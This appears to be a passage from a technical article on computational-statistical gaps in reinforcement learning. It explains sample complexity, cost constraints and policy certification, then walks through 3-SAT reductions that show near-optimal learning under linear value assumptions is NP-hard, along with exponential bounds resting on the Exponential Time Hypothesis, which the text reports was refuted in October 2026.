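# When verifying a policy's safety is statistically possible but computationally intractable

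## Enough data, too much computation: the background

A task has a computational-statistical gap when a modest amount of data is enough to solve it but no fast algorithm can do so, under a stated assumption about which problems are computationally hard. Researchers first studied these gaps in statistics, for example in the search for hidden structure in a network. They also occur in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. There they matter for safety, because a developer may have enough data to determine whether a learned agent will stay within certain limits but no practical way to compute the answer.

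The developer wants to vet a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each situation. Whether a policy is good or safe depends on its environment, so the theory starts with a model of environments.

### Environments, policies and limits on cost

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

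A cart crosses a warehouse in three steps. Before each step, the floor ahead is wet with probability 1/4, regardless of what happened before, and otherwise dry. The cart can drive fast, for a reward of 2, or slowly, for a reward of 1. Driving fast over a wet stretch damages the load and has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The state is the cart's position and the condition of the floor ahead. The horizon H is the number of steps in a run, here 3.

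A policy's value is the average total reward it earns from a given state. A cart that always drives fast earns 6 over the whole crossing, while one that slows down on wet floor averages 1.75 a step, or 5.25 in all. A policy is near-optimal if its value is within a stated margin of the best achievable, so both policies are near-optimal with a margin of 1. When a task has no natural end, theorists usually give later rewards less weight and cut the run off once the remaining weighted reward is negligible, which makes the horizon finite.

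Designers often model safety requirements as limits on a cost that is separate from the reward. An expected-cost constraint limits a policy's average total cost. An anytime constraint sets a budget that the accumulated cost must not exceed at any step of any possible run. A policy can meet one constraint and break the other. The cart that always drives fast has an average cost of 0.75, which is under an expected-cost limit of 1, but it breaks an anytime budget of 1 whenever two or more of the three stretches are wet, which happens in about 16% of runs.

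### Three tasks and the data that each one needs

Sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for a learning task when computing time is unlimited. Running time is the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes, as a function of input size. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They call a task statistically possible if its sample complexity is polynomial in the same sense. In practice, these definitions apply differently to finding a near-optimal policy, finding a policy that meets a constraint, and certifying an existing policy.

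*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) sets out the usual standard for near-optimal policies, which requires the algorithm to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. In an environment small enough to list state by state, with S states and A actions, the number of runs required grows as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but S can be enormous. A warehouse floor with 40 tiles, each wet or dry, has 2^40 possible states, about a trillion. Much of the theory is therefore about environments whose structure makes the data requirement independent of the number of states. In these environments, computing time can become the obstacle.

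An expected-cost constraint barely changes the statistical problem, because the same runs provide data on both reward and cost. "Statistically possible" then means that polynomially many runs are enough to estimate both averages and find a policy that meets the limit, within a small tolerance, and earns nearly as much as any other policy that meets it. Anytime constraints are harder to verify by sampling, because a possible run can violate them even if its probability is one in a billion, and a sample of ten thousand runs would almost certainly miss it. No realistic amount of sampling can rule out such a run. To determine whether a policy satisfies an anytime constraint, a solver needs the transition probabilities, or at least a list of which transitions can occur, and more data doesn't help once it has them.

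Certification means determining whether a given policy has a given property, for example that the cart never drives fast over a wet stretch. The developer has the policy's full description, including every weight if it is a neural network, and an exact statement of the property and of any environment it refers to. This information determines the answer, so the sample complexity is zero and any remaining difficulty is computational. Testing takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Ten thousand independent test runs without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the policy fails in fewer than about 0.05% of runs, but they cannot show that it never fails.

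### Counting scenarios and counting sequences

A very simple family of policies shows how much the data and computation requirements can differ. Suppose the cart loses its floor sensor and must commit in advance to a fixed sequence of H moves, each fast or slow. There are 2^H such sequences. The task is to find the best one, with the total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

One way to compare the sequences is to try them all on the same recorded scenarios. A scenario is a complete list of the chance events in one run, here a list of which stretches are wet. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) described how to record scenarios for any simulated environment by drawing the random numbers in advance, outside the simulator, and reusing them for every policy. Each sequence then has one definite score on each scenario.

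This reuse keeps the data requirement small. Kearns, Mansour and Ng pointed out in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that the number of trials needed grows with the number of policies if each policy gets fresh trials, but only with the logarithm of that number if the policies share them. Their method stored the outcome of both actions at every step, so each trial produced a branching tree of about 2^H entries, where H is the horizon. Ng and Jordan's method avoids the tree by recording random numbers, and its data requirement grows only polynomially with the horizon.

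The exact count takes two standard tools. Hoeffding's inequality deals with a single sequence: if m independent scenarios give it some average score, the chance that this average lies more than ε from the sequence's true value is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound extends this to all the sequences together, since the chance that at least one of 2^H averages is off by more than ε is at most 2^H times the bound for one. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for m gives

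m = [(H + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), a horizon of 30 steps requires about 5,219 scenarios and a horizon of 200 requires about 28,800. Each additional step adds about 139 scenarios. The sequence that scores best on the recordings then has a true value within 0.1 of the best possible, because its score may be up to 0.05 too high and the score of the truly best sequence up to 0.05 too low.

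So the amount of data needed is modest. But each further step also doubles the number of sequences to compare, from about 10^9 at a horizon of 30 to about 10^60 at a horizon of 200. A computer can work through a billion sequences, but even at 10^18 sequences per second, 10^60 would take about 10^42 seconds, far longer than the universe's age of roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

That figure measures only one method, trying everything, so it doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. The cart's speed at one step has no effect on later steps, so an obvious and far better method is to compare fast with slow at each step separately, which takes 400 averages instead of 10^60 comparisons. (The answer is to drive fast throughout, since nothing in the reward discourages it.) This shortcut fails in an environment where early moves affect later ones, but some other clever search might succeed. When full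 maximisation is infeasible, Kearns and colleagues suggested settling for a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves. The recorded scenarios still give a reliable estimate of that policy's value, but no assurance that it is close to the best.

An argument that a problem is hard must cover every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. For problems of this kind, the only arguments in complexity theory are conditional and based on reductions.

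### Complexity classes and reductions

In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. The question "Does some sequence score at least 0.9 on these recorded scenarios?" is in NP because the sequence itself is the certificate, and replaying it on 28,800 scenarios of 200 steps each takes fewer than six million simulated steps.

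For questions in coNP, every "no" answer has a certificate. "Does every sequence score below 0.9?" is in coNP because a single sequence that reaches 0.9 shows that the answer is "no". Many safety questions have this form. One dangerous input is enough to prove quickly that a policy is unsafe, but a proof that no dangerous input exists may have to be very long.

The class RP allows an algorithm to toss coins. The algorithm must never answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it must answer "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Twenty repetitions therefore bring the chance of missing a "yes" below one in a million. RP matters here because learning algorithms rely on random samples, and hardness results about them often hold "unless NP = RP". PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes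 all of NP and coNP. In planning problems where the agent sees the full state, standard methods find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that the version with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as anything in PSPACE.

A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second gives a fast algorithm for the first. The usual starting point is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would put all of NP into P. The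 same is true of any problem to which 3-SAT reduces, and problems of this kind are called NP-hard.

Finding the best fixed sequence of actions is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into an environment with horizon n. At the start of each run, the environment picks one clause uniformly at random and hides it from the agent. At step t, the agent's action sets variable t to true or false. The run ends with a reward of 1 if the chosen values satisfy the hidden clause, and 0 otherwise. Each fixed sequence of actions is therefore an assignment, and its value is the share of clauses it satisfies. Some sequence has value 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so anyone who could quickly find the best sequence could quickly solve 3-SAT.

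The recorded scenarios are only enough to determine a sequence within 0.1 of the best, but finding even that sequence is hard. A theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001 shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than seven eighths of the clauses. The result is a small example of a computational-statistical gap. At a horizon of 200, some 28,800 scenarios are enough, and the number required grows only linearly with the horizon, yet no polynomial-time algorithm finds such a sequence in every environment of this kind unless NP = RP. The environment is also simple, since it has to keep track only of the hidden clause, the step, and whether the clause is satisfied so far. An agent that could see the clause would satisfy it with one well-chosen move, but the problem is hard because a single sequence has to satisfy nearly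 all the clauses.

All of this depends on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP. The question was still open in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, although AI systems had by then settled several other famous problems. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, gives two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Decades of attempts to find a fast algorithm have failed, and one such algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The post gives the second reason more weight and notes that several other popular hardness conjectures have no comparable argument behind them. A related statement, VP ≠ VNP, has since become a theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of it. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P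 ≠ NP, and researchers had treated it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s.

P ≠ NP also gives little information about how long a hard problem takes. It rules out polynomial time for 3-SAT but is consistent with, for example, 2^(√n) steps for a formula with n variables, which is 2^100 when n is 10,000. Researchers who wanted sharper bounds turned to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) restates it as the claim that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). The randomized form, rETH, is the same claim for randomized algorithms. ETH implies P ≠ NP but not the reverse, so OpenAI and Anthropic's refutation of ETH in October 2026 did not disprove P ≠ NP.

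### Worst-case and average-case hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input, but the difficult inputs may be common or rare. Engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems from hardware design, for example, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, meaning that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

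The older computational-statistical gaps are average-case. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) names two of the best known, planted clique and sparse principal component analysis, as forerunners of its own. Planted clique is the search for a fully connected group of k vertices hidden in an otherwise random network of n vertices. Sparse principal component analysis is the search for a direction of high variance that involves only a few of the coordinates in a data set. In planted clique, exhaustive search succeeds once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs k to be on the order of √n. For a network of a million vertices, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. The algorithms in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) lower the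 constant in front of √n but still need k to be on that order.

Nobody has derived the hardness of planted clique from P ≠ NP, and Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that the tools for doing so do not currently exist. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but a large planted clique is easy to find. The evidence for a gap comes instead from proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, such as those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data (for example, by counting the triangles in a network). Wein finds this evidence persuasive as a guide to where the search for faster algorithms is likely to stall, but warns against overconfidence in it.

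For policies, the distinction between worst-case and average-case hardness affects how much we can infer about a particular agent from a hardness result. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that no fast algorithm works on every environment in a class, if the assumption behind it holds, but the environments it constructs may look nothing like an agent's actual environment, such as a warehouse. Cryptographers need almost all instances to be hard, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break. Their assumptions therefore concern randomly drawn instances, and a hardness result based on one of them includes a method for generating environments that are almost always hard.

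## Reductions from satisfiability: finding a near-optimal policy

When an agent must commit to a fixed sequence of moves, that restriction alone might explain why the best sequence is hard to find. Kane and colleagues removed the restriction in 2022. In their setting, the agent sees the full state before every move, each action leads to one definite next state, and there are only two or three actions. The developer also knows the function that gives each state's value, except for its coefficients. Polynomially many samples are enough to determine a near-optimal policy, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds one unless NP = RP. The proof turns a logical formula into an environment where acting well amounts to satisfying the formula.

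### Linear values and the data they need

The optimal value function V gives the value of the best policy from each state. The optimal action-value function Q gives the average total reward for taking a certain action first and following the best policy after that. The 2022 theorem assumes that both are linear in d known features, which are numbers computed from the state, or from the state and an action. For V, linearity means that a single list of d weights, θ, gives the value of every state by the formula V(s) = ⟨θ, ψ(s)⟩, where ψ(s) is the list of the state's features and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the warehouse crossing, the best policy earns 2 for each remaining step, so V needs only one feature, the number of remaining steps, with a weight of 2.

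The learner knows the features but not the weights. If it knew the weights, it could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value. It can't find the d weights by ordinary linear regression, which is easy both statistically and computationally, because regression needs examples of the quantity it predicts, in this case the optimal value V. The learner observes only the rewards along the paths it takes, and these average out to the optimal value only if it already acts optimally.

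Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bilinear Classes* that a polynomial number of runs is still enough, for any number of states and actions. Their algorithm tests all candidate weights on the same data and eliminates those whose predictions for successive states are inconsistent. The result requires that V and Q are linear at every state and that the learner can look up the features of all states in advance. Du and colleagues note that the number of samples can grow exponentially if only Q is linear.

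The TensorPlan algorithm needs less information about the features, since it has access only to those of states it has already encountered. The original version, from *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021), requires only that V be linear. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) extends the algorithm to related settings and bounds its number of simulator queries by a polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where A is the number of actions and δ the permitted loss of value. With two or three actions, this bound is polynomial in d and H. The paper also proves that every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in these settings once A reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2).

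The exponent A comes from the way TensorPlan tests a candidate θ. At every state, at least one action must satisfy the equation "value of this state = reward + value of the next state". The learner doesn't know which action does, so it takes the difference between the two sides for each of the A actions and tests whether the product of these differences is zero. This product is a polynomial of degree A in the weights, with on the order of d^A coefficients, which limits how many tests can yield new information. With three actions, each test has the form "this equation or this one or this one", much like a clause in 3-SAT. Checking one candidate is quick, but the algorithms known in 2022 for finding a candidate that passes every test took time exponential in d or H.

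### Turning a formula into an environment

Kane and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no randomized algorithm running in time polynomial in d finds, with probability at least 9/10, a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the optimum. Total reward lies between 0 and 1 in the environments they construct, and any other constant below 1 could replace the 1/4. The result holds even though the algorithm may request the features, the next state or a random sample of the reward at any state, with each request counting as a single step of computation.

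The construction starts from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and, for the moment, exactly one solution z. Each state consists of an assignment w, which makes every variable true or false, and a depth l, the number of moves so far. All variables start out false. If the current assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, each of the three available actions flips a different variable in the first unsatisfied clause, with the clauses taken in a fixed order. The run ends when the assignment satisfies the formula or the depth reaches the horizon H.

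One of the three flips always leads closer to the solution. All three literals of an unsatisfied clause are false under w, but at least one of them is true under z. The variable in that literal has different values in w and z, so flipping it removes one disagreement.

A formula with three variables shows this in full. There are eight possible clauses on a, b and c, and each one is false under exactly one of the eight assignments. The formula that contains all of them except "not a or not b or not c" therefore has a single solution, in which all three variables are true. Every other assignment violates exactly one clause:

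| Current a, b, c | Unsatisfied clause | Flips towards the solution |
|---|---|---|
| false, false, false | a or b or c | a, b, c |
| true, false, false | not a or b or c | b, c |
| false, true, false | a or not b or c | a, c |
| false, false, true | a or b or not c | a, b |
| true, true, false | not a or not b or c | c |
| true, false, true | not a or b or not c | b |
| false, true, true | a or not b or not c | a |

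A run begins with all three variables false, and the agent can flip a, b or c. Suppose it flips b. The unsatisfied clause is now "a or not b or c". Flipping a or c would bring the agent closer to the solution, while flipping b would undo the first move. The agent flips a. Now only c is wrong, the unsatisfied clause is "not a or not b or c", and flipping c solves the formula on the third move. If the agent had flipped a again instead, it would have been back to two flips from the solution, at depth 3.

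### Rewards that keep the value linear

The environment pays nothing until the run ends. It then pays a reward of 1 with probability

g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, z)) / (H + n))^r

and otherwise 0. Here dist(w, z) is the number of variables on which w and z disagree, r is a whole number that the designer of the environment chooses, and H = n^r. In the three-variable example with r = 2, the horizon is 9. The three-move run above earns the reward with probability (1 − 3/12)², about 56%. One wrong flip, which costs two extra moves, lowers this to about 34%. A run that has not solved the formula after nine moves always ends two flips from the solution, and it pays with probability 1/144.

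For larger formulas the contrast is extreme. With 100 variables and r = 8, a run that heads straight for the solution earns the reward almost certainly, while one that reaches the horizon unsolved earns it with a probability of at most 10^(−112). (The horizon itself is then 10^16 moves.)

Every flip adds 1 to the depth and changes the distance by 1. A flip towards the solution therefore leaves the sum l + dist(w, z) unchanged, and a flip away from it raises the sum by 2. No policy can lower the sum, and the policy that always flips towards the solution keeps it constant, so the optimal value at every state is g(l, w). This also holds at states too close to the horizon to reach the solution, which is why the environment has to reward unsolved runs there. If it didn't, the value at those states would be zero instead of g(l, w).

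The remaining step is to write g as a weighted sum of features. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, the distance is (n − ⟨w, z⟩)/2, which is linear in the entries of z. Raising a linear expression to the power r gives a polynomial of degree r, so each term is a product of at most r entries of z, multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on w and l. The coefficients are the features, and the products are the weights. There are at most 2n^r features. Since each action leads to exactly one state, Q is also a weighted sum of features.

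Anyone with the formula can compute the features without knowing z. But the weights include the n entries of z, so learning the weights means learning the solution.

These environments can be solved with little data. A learner that recognised the construction could keep a list of the clauses it had met. (The three flips identify the variables in the current clause, and the current assignment shows which are negated, since all three literals must be false.) Before each run it would compute a target assignment that satisfies every listed clause, then flip variables to move towards it. As long as it meets only listed clauses, one of the flips leads closer, by the argument above. So within n moves it either meets a new clause or reaches its target, which is the solution unless it violates an unlisted clause. A formula with m clauses takes at most m + 1 such runs, or eight in the example. The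 only computationally hard step is finding the target, which requires solving a 3-SAT problem.

### From a fast learner to a fast solver for 3-SAT

To complete the reduction, we suppose a fast learning algorithm exists and run it on a simulation of the environment. The simulator can compute the transitions and features from the formula, and it can return the correct reward at the solution because checking an assignment is easy. It cannot compute the reward at the horizon, which depends on the distance to the unknown z, so it always returns 0 there.

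The algorithm almost never receives data that distinguishes the true environment from the simulation. Kane and colleagues let it run for up to n^(r²/4) steps, and each visit to the horizon in the true environment gives a reward with probability at most n^(−r²/2) for large n. The chance of seeing any such reward is therefore at most n^(−r²/4). If none appears, the true environment and the simulation produce identical data. They conclude that an algorithm that succeeds with probability 9/10 in the true environment succeeds with probability at least 7/8 in the simulation.

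The optimal value is at least 1/2 and the value of ending at the horizon is far below 1/4, so a policy within 1/4 of the optimum has to reach the solution z. The solver follows the algorithm's policy, checks the final assignment and answers "yes" only if it satisfies the formula. It can therefore err only by missing a solution, which the class RP allows.

The parameter r lets the argument cover every polynomial running time. As r increases, the number of features grows to about n^r, but the horizon reward becomes rarer much faster, occurring at a rate of about n^(−r²). For an algorithm that takes d^q steps, r = 8q is large enough. Each faster-growing polynomial therefore needs its own, larger family of environments.

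Ordinary formulas can have many solutions, in which case the optimal value would depend on the distance to the nearest one and would no longer be a low-degree polynomial. A theorem that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1985 solves this problem with a randomized reduction from 3-SAT to formulas with at most one solution. The reduction adds random conditions such as "an even number of these variables are true". Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, and with reasonable probability exactly one remains at the end. Solving 3-SAT is therefore no harder, up to randomness and a polynomial factor, than solving formulas that have either one solution or none.

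The two-action version splits each choice into two binary choices. The agent either flips the clause's third variable or moves to an intermediate state, where it chooses which of the other two to flip. The value at an intermediate state depends on whether at least one of those two variables is wrong, which is a quadratic condition on z. This raises the degree of the value polynomial from r to 2r and the number of features to about 2n^(2r). Two is the smallest number of actions that gives an agent any choice, so the hardness does not come from having many actions. It also holds in the case where TensorPlan needs the least data.

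### The role of noise in the rewards

Only the final reward is random in these environments. The problem would be easy if each run gave a reward of g(l, w) instead of a reward of 1 with probability g(l, w). An agent that ended a run at the horizon could then calculate its exact distance from the solution, however small the reward. The distance is linear in z, so each such run would give a linear equation in the n unknown entries, and n independent equations would determine them. The random reward has the same average, but an agent needs on the order of 10^112 runs to estimate a probability of 10^(−112).

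This works for every environment with deterministic transitions and rewards and a linear Q. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives an algorithm that keeps the set of weights consistent with its observations and acts on the most optimistic of them. Each suboptimal run fixes the value at some state and action that earlier observations had left open, which removes one dimension of uncertainty. With K features for each of the H steps in a run, at most KH runs can be suboptimal.

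The computation is manageable too. Wen and Van Roy choose each action by solving linear programs, which takes polynomial time when the number of actions is small. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) put the time at O(dH) for the setting with linear V and Q, in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. That paper also strengthens the hardness theorem to an exponential bound, under an assumption that failed in October 2026.

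In one of Wen and Van Roy's tests, the agent had to walk along a chain of 50 states without stepping back to earn any reward. Random exploration would need about 5.6 × 10^14 runs to reach the reward once. Their algorithm, with 20 features per step, learned the route in about 900 runs, close to the theoretical limit of 1,000. It also worked despite small random disturbances in a simulated balancing task, although its guarantee doesn't cover them. So noise doesn't make every problem hard. The hardness theorem relies on noise that hides exactly the information needed to find the solution.

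### Linear values for a whole set of policies

The problem is computationally hard when only the optimal value is assumed to be linear. Under the strongest assumption of this kind, that every policy has a linear action-value function, efficient algorithms exist for a learner with a simulator. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies an assumption between these two. Partial realizability fixes a set of policies and requires every policy in the set to have an action-value function linear in the same d known features, with weights that may differ across policies and steps. The learner has to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the set.

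The main theorem is about greedy policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of a second list of features and take the action with the highest score. The set contains the policies for all possible weights. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one is NP-hard.

The proof uses nearly the same environment as the reduction for fixed sequences of moves. The agent again sets the variables of a formula one after another, but at the end it receives the share of satisfied clauses as its reward, so transitions and rewards are both deterministic. The greedy policies in this environment make the same choice at a given step whatever happened before, so each amounts to a fixed sequence. Håstad's theorem therefore applies too, and it covers any error below one eighth, not only 0.05.

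To make the values linear, Karimi and Tan chose features that count the satisfied clauses and list what remains of each undecided clause. Their example is the formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)". After the agent sets x₁ to true and x₂ to false, the first clause is satisfied and only "not x₃" remains of the second. The satisfied clause has weight 1 for every policy. The remainder "not x₃" has weight 1 for a policy that sets x₃ to false and weight 0 for one that sets it to true. Dividing the sum of the weights by the number of clauses gives a value of 1 for the first policy and 1/2 for the second.

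In these environments, too, the learner soon has all the data it needs. It can reconstruct the whole formula from the feature lists for the two possible first moves, and the remaining work is all computation.

Wen and Van Roy's algorithm solves deterministic problems quickly, but it requires the policy that is optimal from every state to have a linear value, which partial realizability doesn't guarantee here. In the example, an agent that has set x₁ to false and x₂ to true should set x₃ to true, whereas after the opposite choices it should set x₃ to false. No policy in the greedy set does both, so although the set contains a policy that is optimal from the start, it contains none that is optimal from every state. The environment also falls outside the tractable case, in which all policies have linear values. A policy that chooses x₃ according to the earlier moves has no single weight for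 the remainder "not x₃", so its value need not be linear. Karimi and Tan's result therefore limits how far the positive result for all policies can be extended. An algorithm that relies on that positive result may need linear values even for policies that the developer would never use.

Karimi and Tan also studied softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher scores. Many practical learning algorithms train such policies. Karimi and Tan's lower bound here is exponential in roughly d^(1/3), but it assumes rETH and is no longer supported. They also describe the softmax problem as NP-hard. That claim doesn't depend on rETH, because their translation of formulas into environments takes only polynomial time.

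### Whether the hard environments are too artificial to matter

The environment in the 2022 proof is too large to build in practice. For a formula with 100 variables and r = 8, the bound on the number of features, d, is 2 × 10^16. Even if a learning algorithm's running time were only proportional to d, using it to solve the formula would take longer than trying all 2^100 assignments, because simulating each of its requests also takes about d steps. The reduction becomes faster than trying every assignment only above roughly 110 variables. The theorem concerns growth rates and doesn't estimate the computing time for any environment of realistic size.

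That objection is fair against anyone who cites the theorem as evidence that a particular agent is impossible to train or vet, but it is weaker against the theorem itself. Before 2022, researchers hoped for an algorithm with a guarantee of the form "if the optimal values are linear in d features, this finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time". Unless NP = RP, no algorithm can have that guarantee, because it would have to hold in artificial environments too. Any valid guarantee must include a further condition that excludes the hard environments.

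The enormous number of features is also specific to one proof. Karimi and Tan's environments need only on the order of n³ features, about 1.3 million for 100 variables, and involve no rare events. Their construction is artificial in another way, because it uses one list of features to define the policies and another to express the policies' values. It is not known whether the problem stays hard when the two lists are the same.

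Problems without a sequence of states can also be computationally hard. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. In the robust version, a hypothesis assigns each arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and the arm is judged by the worst of them. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) shows that several natural variations on a tractable linear version of this problem are NP-hard. For instance, the problem becomes NP-hard when the set of arms or the set of outcomes is allowed to be a convex shape with edges and corners. The hardness of planning carries over to learning, because a fast learner could find a good plan for a fully known hypothesis by practising on a simulation of it. These results still concern worst cases, but they require only a small change to the tractable version.

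Many practical tasks also contain hard combinatorial problems. For example, planning routes for a fleet of warehouse carts is NP-hard in general. But this hardness alone doesn't mean the theorem covers such tasks, because nobody has shown that their optimal values are linear in a modest number of features.

One difference between the hard environments and easier ones is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Kane and colleagues mention a large gap as one extra assumption that could make fast algorithms possible. In their construction, a wrong flip wastes only two moves out of a very long horizon, so with 100 variables and r = 8 it lowers the value by about 1.6 × 10^(−15). Real tasks may well have larger gaps. But a developer who wants to rely on a large gap has to establish that it exists, and the gap is defined in terms of the optimal values that the learner was supposed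 to find.

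## Exponential lower bounds and the refutation of the assumption behind them

The 2022 theorem rules out polynomial-time learners unless NP = RP, but not a learner that takes d^(log₂ d) steps, where d is the number of features. With 1,024 features, that is about 10^30 steps, far fewer than 2^d, which is about 10^308. To rule out such learners too, Kane and colleagues assumed the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (rETH) and proved a quasi-polynomial lower bound in 2022 and an exponential one in 2023. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH, and therefore rETH, so the assumption behind both theorems is false. The constructions used in the proofs still give bounds of nearly the same form under weaker assumptions.

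### A quasi-polynomial bound from the 2022 environment

The polynomial-time theorem keeps the parameter r of the 2022 environment constant. Kane and colleagues also let r grow with the number of variables n, to about √n / log n. The number of features, about n^r, is then about 2^(√n). A learner can then take about 2^(n/(4 log n)) steps without seeing a reward at the horizon.

This choice of r gives their Proposition 1.6, which states that if an algorithm solves the two-action learning problem in time d^(O(log d / log log d)), then another algorithm solves UNIQUE-3-SAT in time 2^(O(n/log n)). UNIQUE-3-SAT is the version of 3-SAT in which the formula has at most one solution. For 10,000 variables, r is 8 and the three-action version of the environment has about 2 × 10^32 features. If a learner needed 10^64 steps there, roughly d², it could be used to decide whether the formula has a solution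 in about 2 × 10^96 steps, because simulating each of the learner's requests takes about d steps. Trying every assignment would mean checking 2^10,000 of them, or about 10^3010.

Under rETH no algorithm for UNIQUE-3-SAT is that fast, so no learner is either. This result is Theorem 1.5 of Kane and colleagues. Its proof needs a more careful argument about unique solutions than the polynomial-time theorem does, because writing the random conditions of Valiant and Vazirani's reduction as three-literal clauses adds many variables. Valiant and Vazirani's theorem therefore leaves open that UNIQUE-3-SAT takes only 2^(√n) steps while 3-SAT takes 2^n. Kane and colleagues instead used a 2008 result by Calabro and others, which shows that if UNIQUE-3-SAT had algorithms running in 2^(αn) steps for every α above 0, 3-SAT would too.

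### A game played in rounds

The 2022 environment can't give an exponential bound because a learner starts to see rewards at the horizon after about n^(r²) runs, which is only quasi-polynomial in d. An exponential bound needs horizon rewards as rare as e^(−n) in an environment with polynomially many features. The obvious candidate, a reward that shrinks exponentially with the number of moves and the remaining distance to the solution z, would take far too many features to write as a weighted sum, because an exponential function of the distance is not a low-degree polynomial in the entries of z.

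In 2023 Kane and colleagues got around this by building the tiny reward as a product of a great many factors, each close to 1, of which only two ever depend on z.

The game consists of h = αn³ rounds, where α is a small constant, and each round has n steps. Each step uses up one variable for the rest of the round. In the first stage of a round, the environment presents an unsatisfied clause whose three variables are all unused, and the agent must flip one of them. When no such clause is left, the second stage begins. The environment goes through the remaining variables one at a time, and the agent may flip each or leave it.

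In the earlier formula with variables a, b and c, the only solution makes all three true. At the start all are false, and the agent must flip a variable from "a or b or c". If it flips b, the unsatisfied clause becomes "a or not b or c", but b is used up, so the second stage begins. The agent can then flip a and c, in that order, which solves the formula in the first round. If it flips neither, the next round starts with "a or not b or c", and the agent must flip a variable again.

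Flips are not free. If the agent makes x flips in round i, the probability of a reward at the end is multiplied by

g_i(x) = 1 − y + y²/2, where y = x / (n³(3 − i/h)).

This is the start of the Taylor series for e^(−y). A final factor of the same kind penalises the distance from z that remains at the end. Since 3 − i/h falls from 3 to 2 during the game, the penalty for a flip rises slightly each round, so the best policy corrects every wrong variable at the first opportunity. The constant α has to be small because, with fewer rounds, the penalty rises more from one round to the next, and this rise has to exceed the error from replacing e^(−y) with a quadratic.

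In the value of a state, the factors for past rounds are known numbers that don't involve z. The factor for the current round depends on how many unused variables are wrong, and the factor for the next round depends on how many used variables are wrong. Both counts are linear in the entries of z and both factors are quadratic, so the value is a polynomial of degree 4 with at most 2n^4 terms. With 100 variables, this gives 2 × 10^8 features, compared with 2 × 10^16 in the 2022 environment with r = 8.

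### Why the agent has to flip

An agent that makes no flips incurs no penalty, because g_i(0) = 1. If an agent could skip every flip until the last round, it would reach that round with its chance of a reward unreduced. Flipping a correct variable then would lower that chance by about 1/n³, while flipping a wrong one would leave it almost unchanged. About n^6 runs are enough to tell these apart, so the agent could test the variables one by one and recover z in polynomial time.

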